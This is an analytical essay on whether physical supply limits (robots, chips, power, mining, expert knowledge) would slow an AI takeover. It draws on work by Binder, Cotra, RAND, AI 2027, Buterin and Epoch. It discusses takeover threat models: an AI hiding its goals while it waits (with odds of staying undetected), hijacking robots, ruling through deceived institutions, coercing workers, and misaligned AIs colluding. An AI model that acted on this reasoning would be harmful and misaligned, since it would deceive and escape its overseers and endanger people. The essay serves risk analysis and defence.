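Those methods are probably slower than the ones a robot economy would use. Companies chose them when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable machines to save on workers. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel. With nearly free robot labour, the older design might be the better choice. Binder estimates that dropping offices, using cheaper short-lived equipment and making similar changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. He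 is more confident about the offices than about the equipment, because nobody has tested how lightly a rolling mill can be built and still work.

Complex parts are a more serious problem for the model. An input-output table measures inputs in dollars and averages over whole industries. Reducers are a small item there, yet Denain and Rivière found that they could delay production of humanoids worldwide. The most advanced chips could do the same, since they depend on lithography machines from a single company. Binder doubts that chips would slow growth for long, because they are a small share of all equipment and an economy can compensate for long lead times by starting more plants earlier.

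That reply is strongest once the economy is growing steadily, because chip plants can then be ordered years ahead. It is weaker for the first few years, while the plants needed are still under construction. The von Neumann rate is the growth rate of an economy that already has everything in the right proportions, so a count like Epoch's is the better guide to those early years.

Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost slow growth very little. Copper would be the biggest problem. In the series, an economy ten times the present size would need over three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, because the remaining ore is poorer. Aluminium, which is abundant in the earth's crust, could replace copper in most wiring.

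Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Shortages of turbines and grid connections, which already delay data centres, would make the first years of the switch harder.

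### Permission and likelihood

Governments could refuse to allow an industrial explosion. Binder thinks that regulation would slow it but that a lasting ban would probably fail. An automated industrial base could be built almost anywhere, and any country that allowed one would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Binder may underrate how much such a country would first need from others. A country that didn't make its own machine tools and chips would have to import them, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell.

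Vasco Grilo, introducing an interview with Binder on an online forum, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood" (Grilo (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). This is fair, because Binder's input-output model assumes full automation, which does not yet exist, and works out the consequences. It shows that an industrial explosion is feasible under that assumption, but it doesn't predict when full automation will come or whether people will use it to multiply robots and factories.

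By this calculation, ore and the cost of robots would not be enough to hold growth to a few per cent a year if machines did all physical work. Anyone who accepts that premise but still expects slow growth has to identify another constraint. Most sceptics dispute the premise instead. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant, Lee, draws on years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots to argue that physical projects always take longer than people expect.

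Binder accepts that new technology takes time to spread, but calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The same delay would be large in *AI 2027*, where the whole physical build-up, from the first superintelligence to the death of almost everyone, takes two and a half years.

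## Could AI systems do physical work and keep running without people?

Binder's model starts from full automation. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a way to tell when AI would no longer need people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots to maintain and extend all of this.

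The definition depends on what people have built as well as what an AI could do in principle. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if human crews still did the work and there were few robots, the electricity would fail soon after the crews died. Cotra expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. The wait for a new gas turbine is about five years, which suggests she may be too optimistic about the physical bottlenecks.

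### What would have to keep working

Electricity is the most urgent need. Power stations need operators and fuel, lines and transformers fail, and the buildings that house the chips need upkeep. At first, the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their code more efficient. After that, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. Over decades, they would also have to replace materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

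Machines cannot yet run any large industry without people. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra points out that removing all the people from farming would cut output by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because combine harvesters still need people to operate them. In her terms, machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can first produce something without people, however badly. They reach "parity" when losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Self-sufficient AI roughly means adequacy across the whole chain of industries that make and run AI.

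### Why an AI might have to keep people alive

An essay published by AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would also end itself, because people run the power grid, make the grid's spare parts and replace the AI's chips, which last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of chip production, and their engineers learn much of the work by apprenticeship. The essay responds to Yudkowsky's image of a conflict in which everybody on Earth falls dead within the same second. Yudkowsky also thinks an AI would need its own manufacturing first, so the dispute is mostly about how long that would take.

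A superintelligence might work out how to do all this alone, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise beforehand, but according to the essay, running a chip plant or a power grid would be much harder to hide from people than lying about its goals.

This reply is weaker if Cotra is right about the race to automate, because companies would then pay for AIs to practise these skills and nobody would find it suspicious. The essay makes a strong case against a sudden attack in a world like today's, but a much weaker one against a takeover by an AI that waits, as the one in *AI 2027* does.

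A reader commented below the essay that it overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial remedies. For example, if the AI ran a tenth of the world's chips at a time and stored the rest, and if stored chips barely deteriorated, a stock that lasts six years in full use could last up to sixty. Electricity is a harder problem, because the AI would need machines to run and repair power stations from the first day.

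The essay concedes that the argument also assumes the AI cares about the distant future, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. Still, people sometimes commit murder-suicide, so needing human maintainers gives an AI a reason to wait but doesn't guarantee that it would.

### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND arrived at a similar requirement in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it by looking for one. They considered whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The collapse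 of civilisation did not count if some people survived.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, because people are so numerous and widely scattered. It could not rule out extinction through disease. It judged that deliberate heating could be an extinction threat, though AI's role was unclear.

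The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the four capabilities that the report says an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work through key physical systems that computers control
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. The AI would need to survive without maintainers because some people would outlive the first disaster, and it would have to keep acting against them after society had collapsed. By then, the infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly have shut down. This requirement is less demanding than Cotra's, since the AI would have to last only until it had finished, not grow indefinitely.

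Vermeer writes that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause human extinction, and that this could not happen by accident. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He favours AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better surveillance for pandemics. The report's findings are less reassuring than the article's tone, since the report calls the heating scenario a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis.

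The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that humans thought of. It also argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. One reader replied that this changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately considered only extinction.

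The Observatory is right that taking power requires much less than killing everyone. A ruler with living subjects can also make them run the power stations. Cotra thinks that AIs might control the world securely while still depending on people for physical work. An AI that wasn't self-sufficient therefore couldn't safely kill everyone, but it might still be able to take over.

### Two forecasts forty years apart

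In Asterisk, Cotra debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. An appendix to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives a third forecast, for a milestone that is similar to parity in AI production but also includes the ability to win wars.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
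| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046, median about 2076, 10–20% never |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and in war | Median late 2034 |

Parity comes after bare self-sufficiency, because AIs that contribute more than people must be able to produce something without them. Cotra's median for parity therefore implies that she expects self-sufficiency before mid-2032, well within the ten years she gave in January.

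#### Hands

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. They can dance, which is mostly physics, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, just as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for poorer vision.

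Cotra thinks poor control software limits humanoid robots more than poor bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. She still wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robotic hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle to better hands is knowledge or cost.

Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering the price of dexterous robot hands, but that developers have yet to prove the hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost. People's Daily Online, in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), illustrates the difficulty with the task of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

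Dexterous robot hands may matter less than either side suggests. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

#### Breakdowns and repairs

Lee also doubts that robots would last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back.

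The share of robots' work that goes to repairs depends on how long they run between breakdowns and how much work each repair takes. Suppose a robot works for seven days before breaking down, and fixing it, including making the spare part, takes two days' work by another robot. Repairs then use 2/7, or 29%, of all the work the robots do. If the repair takes seven days' work, the robots can do nothing except repair one another, just as horses far enough from the railhead eat everything they carry. If a robot runs for a year between breakdowns, a two-day repair uses only about half a per cent.

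Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype robot as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. Cotra argues that if production of such robots were doubling every year, forecasters should extend the trend, as they do for solar panels. Annual doubling would fit Lee's range, since going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes just over 13 doublings, or about 13 years. At the recent pace for humanoids, a doubling every six months, it would take less than seven years. Lee and Cotra disagree more about whether the robots now in production are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

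Sales may not support such growth for long unless robots become more useful. Li (2026) finds in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* that humanoid makers are cutting prices and expanding production while much of the industry remains unprofitable.

For many jobs, a simpler machine is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes from trailers and containers and now move about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Lee expects companies to keep using specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and hiring people for the rest. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, he will take it as a sign that people are still hard to replace. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones,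 would be a sign that he is wrong.

Cotra expects general machines to replace specialised ones, as happened with mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because companies trained them on a wide range of material.

#### What chip engineers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

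Cotra gives two reasons AIs might cope better. Companies could train them on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. Or AIs might become good enough at learning to start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wonders how large the profit would be. Chip plants have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, so replacing the remaining staff would save salaries without making the plants run much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from opening more plants, since TSMC cannot keep up with demand. Collier adds that the United States lacks trained workers for new plants. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but suspects that the bottleneck is the experts' unwritten knowledge, in which case the most valuable work to automate may also be the hardest.

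His thought experiment is harsher than the situation of an AI that had worked beside the engineers for years and recorded every fault. Much depends on how long people and AIs run the plants together before the people leave. A plant that ran for a year with robots doing all the repairs would be strong evidence for Cotra's view.

#### A mine in Chile and the last one per cent

Some necessary work is scattered around the world. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling cables through crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that robots cannot do, that person has to be in Chile. Collier asked who would bother to automate production of thousands of obscure supplies when the reward is small. Cotra again answers that general-purpose robots would not need a separate design for each task.

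AIs would not need food, clothing and some of the other things that a modern civilisation makes, so their list of essential jobs would be shorter than Lee's, but nobody has worked out by how much. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and count how many people could die today without their deaths affecting the AIs. Input-output tables like Binder's could provide a first estimate, though their averages would hide rare specialists.

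The debate also covers a weaker milestone, in which AI does the thinking and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He first guessed that it would take tens of millions of people, but later said he did not know how many. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work, and Lee said he thought they would not be.

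Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. If the figure is 30 million and robots take over 99% of their work evenly, AI would still need 300,000 people, many of them in remote places. To reduce that number to 3,000, robots would have to do 99.99% of the work. Lee saw a similar step in self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very difficult.

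The number matters because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who were willing, or coerce them.

Cotra also thinks AIs might skip conventional robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He notes that although aircraft outperform birds in some ways, engineers are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

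### Taking over robots that people have already built

An AI might not have to build its own robots if it could take control of other people's. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a person using one. These robots include autonomous cars, drones, and household and business robots. The robots and the people who use AI tools far outnumber the US federal civilian and military workforce that would have to deal with an attack.

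For its worst cases, however, the paper assumes robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run AGI. Few existing robots come close to this combination. The paper notes that a hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A robot that cannot run a large model itself is also less useful to an attacker.

The paper is mainly about attacks, which need robots for a much shorter time than maintaining a power grid does. Stolen robots would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people provide today. The robots could help an AI cause damage well before they could help it survive without people.

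That could change if companies deploy large numbers of general-purpose robots for ordinary commercial reasons. Many of the leading humanoid makers are Chinese, which Vermeer and colleagues regard as an extra risk for the United States. They suggest giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, and allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. They also propose banning AGI from the controllers of mobile robots. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous if misused also make it valuable to its owner, so they see few restrictions, if any, that would not reduce that value.

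## Could an AI do without supply lines of its own?

People maintain robots, chip plants, power stations and factories for pay. An army has to bring supplies to a hostile place, whereas an AI would start inside an economy that supplies it. This difference could undermine the whole comparison with military logistics.

The argument from logistics against a takeover scenario has four steps:

1. The scenario needs some physical capacity, such as robots, chips or electricity.
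2. Somebody has to build that capacity or move it into place.
3. This takes longer than the scenario allows.
4. The scenario therefore fails as written.

In *AI 2027*, production capacity reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière's count of gears and factories suggests that a well-run human effort would reach that capacity at least two years later. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but there is a serious objection to each step.

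### Ruling through existing institutions

Taking power may require far less hardware than the scenarios describe. Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that fewer than 40,000 German officials, about one for every thousand inhabitants, administered occupied France until 1943, and that many of them were unfit or over age. The French state did most of the administrative work, and its payments to Germany reached 55.5% of French output in 1943. French leaders gave more than the armistice required because they expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in Hitler's Europe.

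The Germans needed so few officials because their army had already won. People would need some other reason to obey an AI. In *AI 2027*, the reason is that the company and the government believe the AI is on their side. Joseph Stalin also rose from within a state that others had built, and he took it over by using his post as general secretary of the Communist Party to promote loyal people over several years.

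So a shortage of robots would not necessarily prevent an AI from gaining control. In *AI 2027*, the AI has control long before it kills people, and it needs the robot industry mainly for the killing and for surviving afterwards. A critic who cites a shortage of gears for robots should therefore say which of these steps it would delay. But control through institutions lasts only as long as people obey. If officials discovered that the AI had deceived them, it might suddenly need force.

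### Living off the country

Armies that took their supplies from the countryside they passed through also depended on an economy they did not run, and they did great harm to the peasants, as Bret Devereaux describes in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022).

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz worked out when an army could live off the land, and Davie's *Clausewitz "On War"* gives his figures. In a district with 35 to 55 inhabitants per square kilometre, a column of 30,000 men could live for a day or two on an area of 225 square kilometres. An army of 150,000 could cross such country without supply depots as long as it kept moving. Davie's *Clausewitz & Kankrin* adds that 18 inhabitants per square kilometre were enough if depots provided part of the supplies.

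An army that halted for several days soon ran short of supplies unless it had prepared. It could carry about eight days' food in wagons and knapsacks, and its officials could collect more from further away. If they went twice as far on the second day and three times as far on the third, the area they drew on grew from 225 square kilometres to 900 and then 2,025. In a long war, even collecting over this wider area exhausted the country, and fodder usually ran out first.

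Taking food by force worked poorly. Clausewitz thought soldiers who seized food for themselves could feed a division of 8,000 to 10,000 men at most, so larger armies had to work through local officials. *Tracing the Biscuit* (Reid, 1995) describes how the Duke of Wellington's army bought food in Portugal and Spain during the war against Napoleon. Wellington's agents paid a fair price on the spot, and farmers were usually willing to sell. The French took what they needed and had to scatter to find it, so Wellington could concentrate his smaller army against them.

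Farmers sold to the British only for money they trusted. When British agents had only promissory notes, sellers refused, and people hid corn and cattle in woods and pits. Wellington bought only some of his supplies locally. Most of the essential ones came from depots in Lisbon, Oporto and elsewhere, and the convoys did not always keep the troops fed.

An AI that paid for its supplies would be better placed than either army. Chipmakers and power companies expand because they make money, and a factory, unlike a stripped field, can produce more next year. The AI would not need its own supply system, and nobody would have to know what it wanted the goods for.

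Living off the economy does not shorten the lead times for turbines and gears, however. An AI that does this can use what the economy already makes, which includes a great deal of compute but few humanoid robots, and it would have to wait for anything more.

### When the suppliers stop

Living off an economy also makes an AI dependent on peace. A war could cut power lines, close ports and keep workers at home. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that an AI would need human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years, largely because of chip production. ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers. A chip plant breaks even at about 70% of its capacity and cannot run for long below 50% to 60%.

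dnhkng also doubts that anyone can force experts to share what they know. TSMC and Samsung use the same lithography machines, but by dnhkng's figures more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked in 2025, compared with about half of Samsung's. If a rich and experienced rival could not close the gap in years of trying, an AI that drove TSMC's engineers away would probably struggle too. As with Lee's thought experiment about vanished chip engineers, this applies less to an AI that had already worked beside them.

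The idea that coercion cannot work has less historical support. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied German, Japanese and Soviet rule over other countries and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008), in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, found that France's payments to Germany required a severe cut in consumption. Their paper opens with a French writer's remark that the Germans always bought everything correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

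Germany also conscripted 649,000 French civilians for its own factories. So people often keep working for a ruler they hate, especially if their own state tells them to. But Germany had its own factories and farms to fall back on, which an AI that wasn't self-sufficient would lack. The economists quoted in Wilson Quarterly judged that the French payments were probably close to the maximum "when a state is left intact". An AI that destroyed governments would lose the institutions that made such exploitation possible.

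People can also ruin their own economy to stop an invader. In 1810 Wellington had much of the Portuguese countryside stripped of food ahead of a French army, which halted at the fortified lines outside Lisbon, went hungry and eventually retreated. Portuguese civilians suffered terribly. The equivalent against an AI would be to shut down data centres and the power stations that feed them. A government would hesitate to do this because it would also cut power to its own hospitals and water pumps, and an AI might count on that.

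Stockpiles would help the AI through a short fight, just as eight days' bread helped an army through a halt. A few AIs might survive the collapse of the grid by running on chips with their own solar panels and using robots to scavenge spare parts from empty buildings. But they would have to rebuild industry from very little, and any human survivors would have just as long to find them.

### Waiting, or inventing something better

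A patient AI could wait to fight until it had what it needed. The deadline in a scenario is usually the author's estimate. Unlike Moltke in 1914, an AI might have no reason to hurry. If nobody suspected it, it could let companies build robots at an ordinary pace and act in 2035 instead of 2030.

But waiting carries risks. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people have a 2% chance each month of discovering the AI's goals. The AI would have a 55% chance of keeping them hidden for 30 months, roughly the length of the physical build-up in *AI 2027*. If robots arrived two years later, it would have to hide them for 54 months, and the chance would fall to 34%. The monthly risk might fall as people came to trust the AI, or rise as they got better at examining it. Its developer might also replace it with a model that had different goals, or a rival might build a stronger one. An AI that feared either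 could have a deadline for acting.

New technology might instead remove the need to wait. This weakens the argument more if someone can say what the technology is. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw circuits on silicon without ASML's equipment. They are much easier to build but far slower, so today's companies would not use them for mass production. Suppose, using invented speeds, that an electron-beam machine took 100 hours per wafer and an ASML machine processed 150 wafers an hour. Replacing one ASML machine would then take 15,000 electron-beam machines. With real speeds, a critic could work out the floor space, electricity and time required.

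Nobody can do this for a technology described only as something a superintelligence would invent. Such a technology might exist, but appealing to it would answer any objection about any resource, and would support a takeover in a week as easily as one in ten years. The possibility is a reason to be more uncertain about the date, but not to choose an early one.

### What a delay would change

If the timetable in *AI 2027* fails, the same events could still happen later, killing people in 2032 instead of 2030, or happen on a smaller scale that leaves most people alive under the AI's control. A failed timetable alone is therefore weak evidence about the overall danger.

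A delay could matter much more if people used it to defend themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* underestimates their ability to do so. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that in the story, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

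His main example is the engineered disease that kills almost everyone in 2030. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate detection threefold and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

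Buterin says such defences would work only if local authorities outside the AI's control ran physical security, the AI could not hack all their systems at once, and it did not control information so completely that nobody wanted to prepare. He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that was already powerful, though he does not expect a clean victory for humans. The deterrent would be stronger if the AI still needed people to keep its hardware running.

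He doesn't calculate how many filters and sensors the world would need, or who would install them, so his defences have not passed a supply test either. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, commented that in practice defences often aren't ready before the threat arrives. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis when the problem appeared.

Kokotajlo gives a more specific reply in his *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), an online discussion. He expects the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business by 2029, so that every superintelligence has the wrong goals. These AIs could make a show of funding defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggests asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and becoming suspicious if the AI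 missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on what such an omission meant.

Kokotajlo accepts that real events would probably be messier than the story, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence. He adds that protecting its power grid from hackers would not be enough for France, which would also have to defeat an army of robots from the United States and China. The number of robots therefore matters again, because the AI could not use that army until somebody had built it.

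The supply limits also affect how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson answered that six months "seems fine" if the physical build-up takes years. Suppose both sides start with the same number of robots and grow at the same rate, but one starts six months earlier. The leader has 1.4 times as many robots as the other side if robot numbers double every year, and 64 times as many if they double every month.

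Slow factories could therefore give a rival time to respond, which is a larger benefit than delaying the disaster. But they would not make the rival's AI trustworthy. Lukas Finnveden warned in the same discussion that several AIs with bad goals might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might prefer a deal with humans and expose the others. Other readers doubted that humans could enforce such a deal.

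### Calculating with human-level AIs

Some readers of Buterin's essay thought that discussing particular weapons missed the point. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, wrote that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people could devise. Another reader said that asking the scenario's authors for the likely method meant asking them to think like a superintelligence. If these readers are right, people can't predict what supplies a superintelligence would need.

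Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests a way round this problem. Instead of modelling a superior mind, analysts should calculate what a large number of human-level AIs could do. The proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop it, or what resources they would need.

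If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much cleverer AIs could too, even if nobody can say how. Estimating what the expert-level AIs could do therefore gives a lower bound on what superintelligence could achieve. Binder's solar design for an economy with abundant robot labour is the only public example Epoch AI knows of that states its assumptions about AI in this way.

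The method grew out of exploratory engineering, which means working out what future technology could do before anyone can build it. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* describes its subject as a subset of the capabilities that future technology might have. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used it to argue that rockets could reach space, relying on this equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel)

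A rocket must reach 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the earth's gravity. If it burns hydrogen and oxygen, which can produce an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, it must weigh 12 times as much at launch as it does once its fuel is gone. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre per second, it must weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky was right that liquid fuels could do it, but the first rocket did not reach space until 41 years later. Epoch AI warns that it selected its successful examples and that including the failures might make the record look much worse.

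Denain and Rivière's robot forecast can serve as a lower bound of this kind, because it assumes human engineers and managers. A superintelligence with the same factories and suppliers should make at least as many humanoids, and possibly far more. If a plan can be supplied with human-level ability, a more capable AI could supply it too, but a plan that fails at human level might still succeed with such an AI in charge.

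Failures are still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Suppose expert-level AIs needed 120 month-long experiments to develop self-copying machines, and each experiment depended on the result of the one before. A billion AIs would take ten years, the same as a thousand, because the experiments couldn't be run in parallel. Someone who expected the machines within a year would have to explain how a more capable AI could manage with 12 experiments or make each one ten times as fast. People could then look for evidence in laboratories instead of arguing about intelligence in general.

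The bound also depends on how much hardware each AI is assumed to need. Epoch AI's essay elsewhere gives the example of an AI that runs on one H100. At the 2025 ratio of 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a billion of those would draw about 1,100 gigawatts, more than four-fifths of America's generating capacity. Chan and colleagues' token-based estimate would reduce this to about 100 gigawatts. If cleverer AIs need more chips each, the same power stations will run fewer of them, and the power needed for a billion experts would not support a billion superintelligences.

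To estimate whether AIs would win a fight, we would also need figures for both sides and to know who controls the factories when the fighting starts. A lower bound on what the AIs could build is not enough. A billion expert-level AIs might be able to design a robot army in a year, but so might a billion others working for the defenders.
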